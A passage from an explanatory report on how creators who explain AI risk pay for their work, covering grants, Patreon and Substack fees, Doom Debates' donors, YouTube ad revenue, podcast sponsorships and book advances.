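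Newer funders talk more about views. Mox based its case on viewer-minutes per dollar, keltan on views per dollar, and Frame led its results with pieces and views. This focus makes sense if the aim is to persuade the general public, but a creator who takes this money may face some of the same pressure as one who lives on advertising. Frame's co-founder seems to have noticed the danger. The first lesson she drew was to optimise "for inputs, not outcomes", meaning more videos, more experiments and quicker feedback.

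Grants also help creators stay independent of AI companies. When it sought donations in 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund argued that people who hope to work at an AI company may become less willing to criticise it, and that someone needed to fund independent voices. It said that most other big funders had real or perceived conflicts of interest, because their donors or leaders had invested in AI companies or had close friends running them. It also admitted that being a grantee was often a poor experience.

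But a creator who depends on grants depends on very few people, fewer than the funders' separate names suggest. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. It also recommended $7.8 million over two years for the fund and a sister fund to distribute, according to the Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*. So Miles and Rational Animations, who seemed to have different backers, were partly funded by the same money. The two funders also shared staff. In 2023 EA Funds announced that the Long-Term Future Fund's chair, who had joined Open Philanthropy, would step down as part of an effort to separate them.

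When money is short, creators can lose support for reasons unrelated to their work. Donations shrank at the end of 2022, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor, and the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. By mid-2023 the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the proposals that still passed. Habryka wondered whether lower stipends might be worth the loss of talent because they would help the field survive such shocks.

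The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, having made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's managers had other work they thought more valuable. The manager who wrote it also disliked shaping decisions around legal limits, since grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics took a lot of time and created risk for the parent charity. Most independent creators apply as individuals, so the same difficulty could discourage other charities from funding them. Another pooled fund, run by Longview Philanthropy, was also closing, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

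Two successors accept applications from individuals. The Transformative AI Fund, also at EA Funds, started with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. It focuses on technical safety and policy but also supports work that brings people into the field, which could include some explainers. Giving What We Can won't use its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one, because the team and scope have changed. Creators whom the old managers trusted have to make their case again to people who may not know their work.

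Lightcone Commons, which Habryka started, is much larger. It expected to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round, compared with the old fund's $35 million over nine years, but creators compete for the money with every other kind of AI safety project. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one donor is giving $10 million and another $5 million, and both want to fund a $90,000 podcast, the first pays $60,000 and the second $30,000.

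This system lets a creator win support from one enthusiastic evaluator without persuading a whole committee. But the donors are familiar, including Tallinn, who also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures. A creator who loses the confidence of this circle can still try the Future of Life Institute or look for individual donors on Manifund, but has few other sources of grants for explaining AI risk.

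Critics of the funders see their small number as evidence that the movement is manufactured. When applications opened for the Berkeley residency, the technology investor Marc Andreessen called the core of AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Asked about the charge that the fellows were faking a grassroots movement, one of them, Camden, told Transformer that the programme did fit "the technical definition". Another, Wyn, replied that artists have always needed resources and that audiences still decide whom they like. Transformer noted that Andreessen's firm had just finished an eight-week course for content creators.

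The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's part in the residency was public, so "dark money" is a poor description of it, though a fairer complaint about some grants. Of the Long-Term Future Fund's 141 grantees in the period when it last paid Miles, 25 asked for their public reports to be anonymous and 13 asked for no public report. Some may have had good reasons, such as work on biological weapons, and there is no sign that any were creators. But Zhang suspected that some people asked for anonymity only because having their funding sources public can be annoying, and thought this made it harder for everyone to judge what they read. The Future of Life Institute requires creators to disclose its support, which is better for viewers.

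The field may soon have more donors. EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI could increase the amount people intend to give away by $37 billion to $100 billion a year, with much of the early money going towards making the arrival of advanced AI go well. Some of that wealth belongs to employees of AI companies, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers were already advising funders on how to spend it. Creators would then have more potential funders, but some of them would hold shares in the companies the creators criticise.

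## Donations and paid subscriptions

A creator who can't get a grant, or doesn't want to depend on one, can ask the audience for money. Viewers and readers pay in three main ways: one-off donations, monthly memberships on Patreon or YouTube, and paid newsletters, usually on Substack. If hundreds of people each pay a little, a creator who annoys one of them loses little income. Few explainers have support spread that widely, and the show that has published the fullest financial accounts got most of its money from one viewer.

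### What the platforms take

A one-off donation often goes through a fiscal sponsor. Doom Debates receives gifts through Manifund, whose charitable status makes them tax-deductible for American donors. The creator doesn't have to deliver anything in return, but has to ask again when the money runs out. Transaction fees can reduce what people give. One Canadian told the show's host, Liron Shapira, that he would have given more if he hadn't been losing 4 to 6% in credit card fees.

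Patreon, the best-known membership site, collects a monthly payment from each supporter and passes most of it to the creator. It keeps 10% if the creator opened the page after 4 August 2025. Creators with older pages pay 5%, 8% or 11%, depending on their plan. They keep that rate unless the page comes down, even briefly, according to Patreon's *A standard platform fee for new creators*.

Card processing costs another 2.9% plus 30 cents, according to Patreon's *Creator fees overview*, so a creator on the new plan keeps $8.41 of a $10 payment. The 30 cents is a larger share of small payments, so a $3 membership loses almost 23% to fees. Patreon takes a further 2.5% when a supporter pays in a different currency from the creator's. In *Patreon cuts deep inside creators' pockets*, Jatan put the real cut at about 14 to 17%, roughly what a $10 membership loses on the older 8% plan.

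Apple can cost a creator more than Patreon does. When someone outside the United States buys a membership in Patreon's iPhone app, Apple takes 30% and Patreon takes its fee, leaving the creator about $6 of every $10. Americans can avoid Apple's charge by paying through Patreon's website. YouTube has long kept 30% of channel memberships, leaving the creator $7 of every $10.

Substack also takes 10%. Its payment processor, Stripe, takes 2.9% plus 30 cents, and another 0.7% for recurring billing. Crystal calculated in *Substack for Course Creators* that a writer loses 17.4% of an $8 monthly subscription but 14.2% of a $50 annual one, because Stripe charges the 30 cents once a year instead of 12 times. On a $10 monthly payment, Patreon's and Substack's fees differ by only seven cents, so the choice between them matters much less than how many people pay.

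### How many subscribers make a salary

Suppose a writer on Substack wants $50,000 a year before tax, half of what Trazzi asked for his clips, and has no production costs.

yearly income = paying subscribers × 12 × (monthly price − fees)

Fees take $1.66 of a $10 monthly subscription, which leaves the writer $8.34 a month, or about $100 a year, per subscriber. The writer needs 500 subscribers to earn about $50,000 a year.

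| Monthly price | Writer keeps per subscriber per year | Subscribers needed | Audience needed if 1% pay | Audience needed if 4% pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $48 | 1,037 | about 104,000 | about 26,000 |
| $8 | $79 | 631 | about 63,000 | about 16,000 |
| $10 | $100 | 500 | 50,000 | 12,500 |

Few AI explainers have published the share of their followers who pay, so both rates in the table come from Doom Debates. The 1% rate is an assumption from *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (Shapira, 2026), in which Shapira told the Frame fellows that he couldn't fund his show from a few thousand people if 1% of them paid $10 a month. With 3,000 followers, 30 people would pay a total of $300 a month before fees.

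The 4% is an estimate from the show's results. Shapira had about 1,000 Substack subscribers in February 2026 and in September reported Substack revenue of $4,700 a year (Shapira, 2026). If every paying subscriber was on the $10 monthly plan, 39 people were paying, or about 4% of the February list. The true rate was lower if the list had grown by September.

The share of readers who pay for Casey Newton's Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, is probably within or above this range. After two years it had just under 75,000 readers, and "thousands" of them paid, according to Nieman Lab. Even 2,000 paying readers would be 2.7%. But Newton already had about 24,000 readers when he left his job at The Verge.

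A writer who doesn't ask for money will earn much less per reader. Hannah Ritchie, in *Under-the-hood of writing on Substack*, wrote that her newsletter, which isn't about AI, had 56,000 subscribers and pledges worth about $30,000 a year. She never asks for money and hasn't turned payments on. The pledges come to 54 cents per subscriber a year, and at that rate she would need about 93,000 subscribers to earn $50,000 a year before fees. She was confident she could reach about $50,000 within six months if she treated the newsletter as a full-time job.

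All these rates are for people who have given a writer their email address. Someone who has watched a single YouTube video has shown much less interest, so a video-maker should expect a smaller share of viewers to pay.

A self-employed writer may also need more than $50,000. Adding the 20 to 40% that Habryka allowed for self-employment would raise the target to $60,000 to $70,000, or 600 to 700 subscribers at $10 a month. Some subscribers will also cancel. If 3% left every month, a writer with 500 would need 15 new ones a month to keep the same income.

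### Living from a newsletter

The clearest evidence that someone can live from a newsletter about AI comes from Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI. The newsletter covers the technology broadly, so he is not quite an AI risk explainer. In his January 2026 *Disclosure Statement*, Lee wrote that the newsletter had been his full-time job since March 2023 and that he had no outside donors or investors. He said the newsletter had supplied more than 90% of his income since the start of 2024, and he expected it to be his only income in 2026.

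The 90% figure excludes the first ten months, when a new newsletter usually earns least. Lee lists his sources of financial support back to 2008, including a share of ticket sales from a conference he helped promote in 2025. Readers can check the list for conflicts of interest, but a percentage doesn't show how well the job pays.

Zvi Mowshowitz is much more central to the debate about AI risk, but his income is harder to estimate. He describes paid subscriptions as "enabled and encouraged", but puts nothing behind a paywall. Reletter's directory entry for his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, lists "hundreds of paid subscribers" and more than 1,100 issues over five years.

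"Hundreds" of paid subscribers could mean 200 or 999. At an assumed $10 a month, Mowshowitz would keep between about $20,000 and $100,000 a year after Substack's fees, which ranges from a side income to a good salary. His real prices may differ, and the estimate excludes any donations or income from other work. Subscriptions may support him fully, but the public figures aren't precise enough to tell.

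His paying subscribers get nothing that free readers don't. They pay so that he can keep writing, which makes the subscription closer to a donation than a purchase. A paywall might persuade more people to pay, but it would also hide his work from people who don't yet care about AI risk, and they are the readers a writer on the subject has most reason to reach.

Charging for articles also creates obligations. Ritchie worries about taking people's money and then failing to deliver. Programmable Mutter's *Why this is not a paid newsletter* quotes Newton as saying that a media business works only if somebody wants to pay $10 a month for whatever the reporter writes. This need can pull a writer towards the subjects paying readers like best. Henry Farrell, the political scientist who writes the newsletter, would rather keep it free and live on his academic job, but few independent explainers have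 one.

Some of the best-known writers did not build their income from subscriptions alone, because Substack also paid them advances. Scott Alexander, who often writes about AI risk on Astral Codex Ten, received one and has responded to critics who said the payments misled newcomers about how much they could earn from readers.

### Robert Miles's patrons

Rob Miles has combined memberships with grants. In May 2021 he told Spencer Greenberg, in *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), that YouTube was not a source of income for him. He said his Patreon supporters and the Long-Term Future Fund let him make good work without chasing views.

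He needed that freedom because he wanted each video to be the best available on its subject, often threw away half-finished ones, and released the rest at irregular intervals. YouTube favours people who upload regularly, so he was glad to treat it as free video hosting.

Patrons had early access to a private server on Discord, a chat service, where about a hundred of them talked about AI safety. They also helped Miles answer viewers' questions, since he didn't have time to answer them all well. A bot called Stampy copied questions from his YouTube comments into the server, and patrons discussed them and wrote replies. When enough people had endorsed a reply with a "stamp", the bot posted it on YouTube. Stamps from people whose own replies had received many stamps counted for more. Miles planned to open the server to people who didn't pay.

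He didn't tell Greenberg how much Patreon brought in. If a hundred people each paid $10 a month, he would keep about $10,000 a year after the fees Patreon now charges new creators, and at $5 a month he would keep less than $5,000. His actual Patreon income may have been much higher, since some patrons may not have joined the server and others may have given more. A grant he received two or three years later included $71,000 for his own pay.

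A hundred people is also a tiny part of his audience. His videos were averaging roughly 100,000 views by the time of his 2020 grant, so there was about one server member for every thousand views. If one viewer in a thousand paid $10 a month, a creator would need about half a million regular viewers to earn $50,000 a year.

Miles saw Patreon as partly a return to an older way of supporting the arts. In the past, he said, a few rich patrons usually paid, whereas Patreon lets many people pay a little each. Doom Debates' funding is closer to the older model.

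### Doom Debates and its largest donor

Shapira started the show in mid-2024 and worked without pay for the first year. His startup, a relationship coaching company, covered his bills. Early on he spent about $250 a month, mostly his own money, on contractors who made clips and thumbnails.

Then a viewer gave Shapira a one-time gift of one Bitcoin, worth more than $100,000 at the time. Shapira told the Frame fellows that he immediately hired a full-time producer, Ori Nagel, and paid professionals to build a studio. By 2026 production cost $150,000 a year, 50 times his early spending. Of that, $120,000 was Nagel's salary, and the rest went to interns and other outside help.

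The show's regular income is $4,700 a year from Substack subscriptions and about $5,000 from advertising, which together cover less than a month of production. Shapira would need about 1,500 subscribers at $10 a month to cover $150,000, nearly 40 times as many as his subscription revenue implies. He would need about 2,000 to also pay himself $50,000.

So Shapira asks for large gifts. Anyone who gives at least $1,000 becomes a "Mission Partner", with access to a private Discord channel and early episodes, and a chance to help shape the show. He offers this openly, but it gives large donors a say that ordinary viewers don't have. The $10 tier unlocks no extra content. It was the only recurring payment Shapira could accept when a viewer asked in early 2026 how to give $50 to $100 every month.

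Supporters give for different reasons. One enjoyed the show more than Netflix and pointed out that Netflix costs money too. Another gave the price of a subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to feel less guilty "when the Day comes".

In August 2026, Shapira's *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* reported that viewers had given more than $200,000. Three people gave $185,000 of it, in amounts of $150,000, $20,000 and $15,000. Another 18 gave $1,000 to $5,000 each, and 49 gave $10 to $500 each. Together, those 49 gave at most $24,500, enough for about two months of production. The number of donors had grown from 25 in February to 70 in August, but most of the money still came from one person.

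The show needed another $50,000 to keep up its pace through the end of the year. Shapira appealed for it, and one viewer gave the whole amount. The gift didn't go through the show's Manifund page, so the page's public total didn't include it. One supporter had calculated from the available figures that the show was still $13,000 short, and learned about the gift only when Shapira replied.

The $50,000 seems to have come from the show's largest donor, whose total on the updated donor list had risen from $150,000 to $200,000. Nobody else on the list had given more than $20,000, so if the list is complete, the Bitcoin must have come from this donor too. One viewer therefore seems to have paid for the show's expansion in 2025 and then rescued it a year later.

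Doom Debates now reports over $250,000 in total donations from 78 people. The total is about $267,500 if each gift was the smallest in its band, and $381,000 if each was the largest. The largest donor has therefore given between 52 and 75% of the money. The share is probably near the top of that range, because Shapira would be unlikely to describe $350,000 as "over $250k". If the total is $267,500, the other 77 people have given about $67,500, which would pay for five to six months.

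Shapira is right to call the show almost 100% viewer-funded, and no advertiser or foundation can tell him what to say. But a show with one dominant donor can lose its budget as suddenly as a channel that depends on one foundation. Private donations have no renewal date, and a donor can stop giving without explaining why. Shapira also said a couple of his donors made their money in cryptocurrency, so a fall in the market could reduce what they give.

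A rich fan can decide much faster than a grantmaker. By February 2026 Shapira had applied to the Future of Life Institute's media programme but received nothing, although he knew two of its founders personally. Manifund's own users had given him a few thousand dollars, but most of the money on his Manifund page came from viewers he had sent there. There is no public sign that the largest donor has asked for anything in return.

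Shapira, the host, took no income from the show in 2024 or 2025 and has promised to take none in 2026 or 2027. Viewers are paying for a producer and better episodes, while Shapira lives on other income. A host without a startup would also have had to raise a salary, or quit before the first large gift arrived.

In September the show had about $50,000 in the bank, enough for four months. It needs another $150,000 for 2027. If the money runs out, Nagel will lose his salary and Shapira plans to carry on alone, with fewer and rougher episodes and less prominent guests.

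## Advertising and commercial sponsors

People watch Doom Debates on YouTube for more than 20,000 hours a month, and the ads bring in about $5,000 a year, or roughly two cents per watch hour. The Cognitive Revolution, another show of long conversations about AI, has taken in about $250,000 a year from sponsors and YouTube. Audience size may explain part of the gap, but it also matters that YouTube sells the ads on Doom Debates automatically, while The Cognitive Revolution has sponsors of its own.

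### Joining YouTube's revenue programme

A new YouTube channel earns nothing from ads. To join the YouTube Partner Program and receive a share of the ad revenue, a creator needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of public viewing in the past 12 months or 10 million views of Shorts, YouTube's short videos, in the past 90 days. Hours gained by advertising a video don't count. YouTube then reviews the whole channel, usually within about a month. Until the creator is accepted, YouTube may run ads on the videos without sharing the revenue.

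Joining the programme will soon be harder. In August 2026 YouTube announced that, from 1 February 2027, new applicants would need 8,000 hours or 20 million Shorts views. Creators already in the programme keep their places.

The former PauseAI communications director who was living on his savings had about 6,000 views a month on long YouTube videos. If each view lasted four minutes, a third of a 12-minute video, he would reach 4,800 hours in a year. That is enough to qualify now but not after January. At two cents an hour, missing the deadline would lose him only about $100 a year.

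The new rules are tougher on people who make short clips. Even creators already in the programme will earn from Shorts only while they have at least 10 million views over the past 90 days. Frame's first 11 fellows together drew an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks. At that rate, a single channel with all of those views on Shorts would only just stay above the minimum.

YouTube can also currently stop paying a creator who has posted nothing for six months. From February, a channel will count as active if people watch it for 1,000 hours in a year, even if its owner uploads nothing, according to PPC Land. This suits someone who works like Rob Miles, whose old videos still get views during long gaps between new ones.

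### How a view becomes money

When someone opens a video, YouTube automatically chooses an ad through an auction and a few other sales channels. YouTube's *How ads show on videos you monetize* explains that the choice depends partly on the video's metadata and on whether advertisers would be comfortable with the video. Advertisers can also target specific places, devices and interests. Sometimes no suitable ad is available, and the view earns nothing from advertising.

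Creators receive 55% of the net revenue from ads on their long videos and 45% of the money that YouTube allocates to their Shorts. Subscribers to YouTube Premium don't see most ads, so YouTube sets aside 30% of their net subscription payments, allocates it among creators according to watch time and views, and pays them the same 55% or 45% share. Makers of long videos therefore get about 16.5% of the net subscription payments attributed to their work.

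Advertisers pay more to reach people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia than in most other countries, so the Chilean student at the Berkeley camp would probably earn less per view than an American with an equally large audience. YouTube says many advertisers also bid more just before holidays. Video length affects earnings too, because YouTube allows mid-video ad breaks only in videos of at least eight minutes.

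Ad prices also depend on a video's subject. AIR Media-Tech's *What Is YouTube CPM?* gives 2026 median payments per thousand views that carried ads, from $1.59 for children's videos to $5.91 for education and science. SubSub's *The State of YouTube 2026* cites rates above $10 to $20 for finance, business and technology. AIR Media-Tech's medians are the safer guide because SubSub describes its figures only as "commonly cited", though both companies sell services to creators.

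To turn these prices into RPM, a creator also needs to know what share of views carry ads. vidIQ's *YouTube CPM* puts the usual share at 40 to 60%.

RPM = advertisers' payment per thousand views with ads × share of views with ads × 0.55

If half the views carry ads, the median ad price for education and science gives an RPM (revenue per thousand views) of about $1.63. A technology channel would get $2.75 if advertisers pay $10 per thousand ad views, and $5.50 if they pay $20. At these rates, a creator needs 9 to 31 million views a year to earn $50,000. One Substack subscriber paying $10 a month earns a writer about $100 a year after fees, the same as about 36,000 views at an RPM of $2.75.

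Even creators with large, loyal audiences have struggled to live on this income. *Does YouTube have a future*, by Broderick and Bumas, lists several who had asked viewers for direct support, including the physicist Dianna Cowern and the aviation channel Mentour Pilot. The owner of a channel on the history of Nintendo games started a Patreon page as a last attempt to keep going and quickly gained several thousand subscribers.

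### Frightening subjects

A creator can lose much of the ad income from a video if YouTube decides that advertisers would object to it. YouTube marks such videos with a yellow dollar icon and limits the ads on them. The title and thumbnail can affect the decision, according to Search Engine Journal. These limits could affect explainers of AI risk, who often talk about weapons, engineered diseases and mass death.

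In January 2026, YouTube loosened its rules so that dramatised videos about controversial issues can earn ad revenue if they aren't graphic. The company said its guidelines "had become too restrictive" and had penalised topics that advertisers were willing to appear beside, according to Storyboard18's *YouTube eases ad rules for videos on sensitive topics*. In March, YouTube clarified that shocking footage of young-looking characters in distress, with body parts or gore, can't earn ad revenue.

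These changes weren't about AI, but under them a calm conversation about extinction should be fairly safe, while an animated story in which machines kill people is riskier, especially if the killing is bloody.

Many creators also bleep words such as "kill" and "suicide" because they believe YouTube shows videos containing them to fewer people. AI in Context's video about "MechaHitler" provides mixed evidence of this kind of suppression. It never appeared on YouTube's "hype" leaderboard, which ranks videos by viewers' votes, although the team thought it had enough votes. That suggests YouTube may have limited its reach. But the video still drew 2.7 million views, and its ratio of comments to views looked normal. The team member who discussed this doubted that YouTube had suppressed the video much.

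The video got fewer views than the channel's first, but the team had other explanations, including a weaker emotional ending and less sharing between friends. The evidence is also about reach, not advertising rates. A charity can be satisfied with 2.7 million views that earn very little, but a creator who lives on ads also needs those views to bring in ad revenue.

### What two cents an hour can pay for

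The Doom Debates figure of 2.1 cents per hour is $5,000 divided by 240,000 hours. Both numbers are rounded, and the audience may have been growing when Shapira reported it. If people watched an average of only 10,000 hours a month over the year, the true rate was 4.2 cents.

Published RPMs can't be compared with this rate directly, because some viewers stay much longer than others. At an RPM of $2.75, a thousand people who each watch for ten minutes produce 167 watch hours and $2.75, or about 1.7 cents an hour. The same calculation gives these rates for other cases:

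| RPM | 5 minutes per view | 10 minutes per view | 15 minutes per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.63 (education and science median) | 2.0 cents | 1.0 cent | 0.7 cents |
| $2.75 (technology at $10) | 3.3 cents | 1.7 cents | 1.1 cents |
| $5.50 (technology at $20) | 6.6 cents | 3.3 cents | 2.2 cents |

The average viewer of Trazzi's most popular podcasts watched 12% of an episode, which would be about 14 minutes of a two-hour show. If Doom Debates viewers watch for as long, two cents an hour implies an RPM of about $5, close to the top of the published range. If they leave after six minutes, the RPM is about $2. Either way, the show's advertising seems to pay at least as well as an ordinary channel's. The table may understate what long videos earn, since someone who watches for 15 minutes can see several ads, which raises the RPM.

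Ads might not cover production costs even with a much larger audience. Shapira estimates that people spend about 25 times as long watching and listening to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast as they spend on Shapira's own show, Doom Debates. If Doom Debates had 25 times its present YouTube audience and earned the same rate, ads would bring in $125,000 a year. Production costs $150,000 a year, excluding any pay for Shapira.

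The shortfall is small and depends on the assumptions. If ads earned 2.5 cents per watch hour, the larger audience would cover production costs, and at 3.3 cents it would also pay Shapira $50,000. But a show of that size might need more staff. Doom Debates currently spends about 63 cents on production per watch hour, 30 times what it earns from YouTube ads.

Even a popular video can earn less than it cost to make. People watched AI in Context's first video for 1.4 million hours. At two cents per hour watched, it would have earned about $29,000, which wouldn't have covered the crew and studio, let alone the staff.

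### Slots that hosts sell

Podcasters usually sell advertising themselves or through an agency. The host reads a message during the episode, and the sponsor pays according to the number of listeners. In Swyx Mixtape's *Podcast Economics*, the podcasters Jordan Harbinger and Cal Newport put the price at about $25 per thousand listeners, or $35 to $40 for science and education podcasts, compared with $2.50 on YouTube. An agency that sells the slots keeps 15 to 30%.

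Part of their explanation was that more podcast listeners are working adults in countries where the sponsor sells its product. A YouTube audience includes children without credit cards and people in places where the sponsor doesn't deliver.

Even at the higher price, a small show earns little from ads. Doom Debates has over 10,000 podcast downloads a month, so at $25 per thousand, one ad in every episode would bring in about $3,000 a year before an agency's cut. Selling ads also takes time and confidence. The interviewer Andrew Warner published three episodes a week for a year before he felt ready to look for sponsors. He recalls in *Sponsor Revenue* that he began at $750 an ad and later raised his price.

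Newsletter writers sell space in much the same way. Farnam Street limits each issue to one sponsor, sells packages of three, six or 12 issues, and tells buyers to expect 5,000 to 12,000 clicks from more than 900,000 subscribers, according to its *Inquire about Sponsorship* page. At that rate, a newsletter about AI risk with 10,000 subscribers would deliver roughly 55 to 135 clicks. Few companies would pay much for so few clicks unless the readers were unusually good customers.

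### Why The Cognitive Revolution earns more

Labenz's audience includes many such customers, judging by the advertisers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Sponsors* lists Oracle's cloud computing service, accounting software, tools for security audits and several products for building AI agents. A few others, such as a life insurance broker and an electrolyte drink, would suit almost any podcast. Many ads include a discount code or special link so the sponsor can see whether the show brings in buyers.

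Over two years the show spent about $500,000, half on production and half on Labenz's salary. Abramovitch estimated its revenue at about the same amount, so it broke even after paying Labenz roughly $125,000 a year. Because of Labenz's experience, Abramovitch valued his time at twice that, which raised the estimated cost to $750,000, of which revenue covered about two-thirds.

Abramovitch still described the show as one that "makes money", and he is right in the sense that it earns Labenz a living, since he gets a good salary without asking for donations. But the show hasn't made a profit if Labenz's time is worth $250,000 a year. The figures are also rough. Abramovitch said he was open to changing them, and he didn't separate sponsors' payments from YouTube's.

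Patel has published more about the audience that sponsors pay to reach. He surveyed more than 660 of his listeners in June 2024. In *Sponsor the podcast*, he tells potential sponsors that 18% of respondents control a yearly budget above $1 million, about 24% have led their companies to buy something worth more than $100,000, and 45% work in AI. He notes that respondents found the survey through his Twitter account, so they are probably more involved in technology than his typical listener.

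Even a much less impressive audience could be valuable to advertisers. Suppose a company sells software for $50,000 a year and pays $5,000 to reach 10,000 listeners. That is $500 per thousand, 20 times the ordinary podcast price, but if one listener's employer signs up, the company takes in ten times the cost of the ad. An employer looking for engineers can reason the same way, and the trading firm Jane Street is among Patel's sponsors.

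Commercial sponsors encourage explainers to seek a different audience from the one newer grantmakers want to reach. The Berkeley residency, for example, was meant to reach people who follow fashion or comedy and rarely think about AI. Companies that sell business software pay most to reach people who already work with it.

Patel hasn't published his revenue. His sponsors get a 60-second message written for each episode and a mention in his newsletter. In a progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that advertisers pay "a lot of money" and that each ad takes him more than a day of work. In the same update, he recalled a long period when he was always about two months from quitting.

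Even less is known about the Species channel's income. Drew Spartz earns money from it, and Abramovitch ranked it with The Cognitive Revolution among the most cost-effective in his comparison, but he gave no revenue figure. Spartz spent $100,000 on videos, and at the RPMs above he would need 18 million to 61 million views to recover that from YouTube ads alone.

### AI companies as sponsors

An audience full of engineers and executives also attracts companies that build AI. Patel's two long-term sponsors are Google and Labelbox, which supplies training data for AI. According to CastFox, some 2026 episodes of the *Dwarkesh Podcast* carried ads for Google's Gemini models and the AI coding tool Cursor. Anthropic's Claude has sponsored *The Cognitive Revolution*.

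A host may go easier on a company that pays for the show, even without being asked. A host who knows that a sponsor will soon decide whether to renew may drop a hostile question without thinking of it as a favour. Patel promises each sponsor that he won't advertise its direct competitors during their partnership, which may make it harder to replace one AI company's money with another's.

Google's position is unusually strong. Patel has interviewed Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, so he could lose interviews as well as income if he quarrelled with the company. Google also owns YouTube, runs the ad auction and sets the rules on frightening subjects. A creator who turns down every AI sponsor but earns money from YouTube still depends on a company that develops advanced AI. There is no public sign that Google has used this position against people who warn about AI.

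Neither Patel's nor Labenz's sponsorship page includes a conflict-of-interest policy. One former sponsor praised Patel as "picky on endorsements". This shows that he turns some companies away, but not how he treats those he accepts. Listeners at least hear who the sponsors are, but they would rarely learn that a host had softened a question to keep a guest.

Sponsored episodes have still covered AI risk and a sponsor's competitor, which is somewhat reassuring. Claude sponsored an episode about a model from MiniMax, a Chinese rival of Anthropic, and the conversation included alignment and safety. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI AMA* has sections on existential risk and AI takeover. Its sponsors were Oracle, which sells computing power for AI; Oracle's NetSuite software; and 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on making AI safe. Sponsorship could still have affected the tone, and finding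 out would mean comparing how Labenz and Patel question sponsors with how they question other companies.

The number of sponsors also matters. The Cognitive Revolution lists more than a dozen, so it could probably carry on without Anthropic's money. Patel has two long-term sponsors and may find it harder to lose Google, though he can also sell paid subscriptions and approach many other companies.

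Some hosts avoid the problem by taking no pay. *He Took No Pay for the Hardest Questions in Tech* (PodSubs, 2026) argues that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt can question AI companies freely because he earns nothing from his podcast. Shapira has made a similar choice. But both men had other careers first, and an unpaid host still depends on sponsors if they pay the producer's salary.

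## Books as income

A publisher usually pays an author an advance before anyone has bought the book, so an author, like a grantee, can have money to live on while the work is unfinished. The advance is an early payment of royalties, the author's share of sales. Authors normally keep it even if the book sells badly, but they get nothing more until the book has "earned out", meaning that their royalties have covered the advance.

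### How a book pays

Advances arrive slowly. Most publishers pay them in three instalments, when the author signs the contract, submits the full manuscript and publishes the book, according to a BuzzFeed explanation quoted in Monster Hunter Nation's *Fisking Buzzfeed, Because They Don't Understand How Writers Get Paid*. In *A New Model for Publishing?*, the novelist Chuck Palahniuk says an agent who sells a book takes a 15% commission.

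The newsletter Rage Against the Algorithm (2025) describes its writer's experience with a $150,000 book advance. The second instalment, $45,000 ($38,000 net), came 22 months after the first. The writer had no income in 2024 and warned that, in average circumstances, the money might not have lasted long.

Many advances are much smaller. Austin Henley was offered $5,000 for a technical book of at least 115,500 words, about four cents a word. He didn't negotiate because he had a day job. A bestselling novelist quoted in Boing Boing's *$50k novel advance == "almost qualify for foodstamps"* (2009) received a $50,000 advance, lost half of it to the agent and other costs, and ended up about $2,500 above the American poverty line.

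American publishers commonly pay royalties of 10% of the list price on the first 5,000 hardcovers, 12.5% on the next 5,000 and 15% after that. For e-books and audiobooks, they commonly pay 25% of what they receive from the retailer. The table applies these rates to the prices of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Book Outlet gives the hardcover's list price as $30, and Apple Books sells the e-book for $13.99. The book's authors may have different terms.

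| Format | Common royalty | Author's royalty per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcover, first 5,000 copies | 10% of $30 | $3.00 |
| Hardcover, next 5,000 copies | 12.5% of $30 | $3.75 |
| Hardcover, after 10,000 copies | 15% of $30 | $4.50 |
| E-book, if the retailer keeps 30% | 25% of $9.79 | $2.45 |
| Audiobook, if the publisher receives $10 | 25% of $10 | $2.50 |

Suppose an author gets a $60,000 advance for a book that takes three years. The agent keeps $9,000, which leaves $51,000, or $17,000 a year before tax and research costs. If every buyer chose the hardcover, the book would earn out after about 15,800 copies:

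5,000 × $3.00 + 5,000 × $3.75 + 5,833 × $4.50 ≈ $60,000

If half the buyers chose an e-book or audiobook, with a royalty of about $2.45 a copy, the book would have to sell about 20,500 copies to earn back its advance. Until then, the author would receive only the advance. To earn $50,000 a year over the three years, after the agent's share, the author would have to sell about 54,000 copies in the same mix of formats.

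### A bestseller that lost money

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale on 16 September 2025. Nate Soares wrote in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been working on it for over a year and that their employer, MIRI, was putting a lot of resources into it. They chose a large publisher, Little, Brown. A MIRI colleague explained that self-publishing would probably have reached a much smaller audience.

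The campaign began four months before publication. Preorders count towards first-week sales, which decide a book's place on bestseller lists, and early preorders also affect how many copies the publisher prints. Soares's publishers told him that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of making a list and 20,000 would be "a big deal". He asked readers with large followings to coordinate the timing of their posts, and said the campaign had professional publicists and a "healthy" advertising budget. People who preordered could attend online events with the authors, including one that also featured the popular blogger Tim Urban, according to MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Supporters could also enter a competition to design advertisements for the book.

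The book reached number seven on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number eight for hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The ranks don't include sales figures, but Publishers Weekly's lists, which use BookScan sales data, allow a rough estimate of how many copies it sold.

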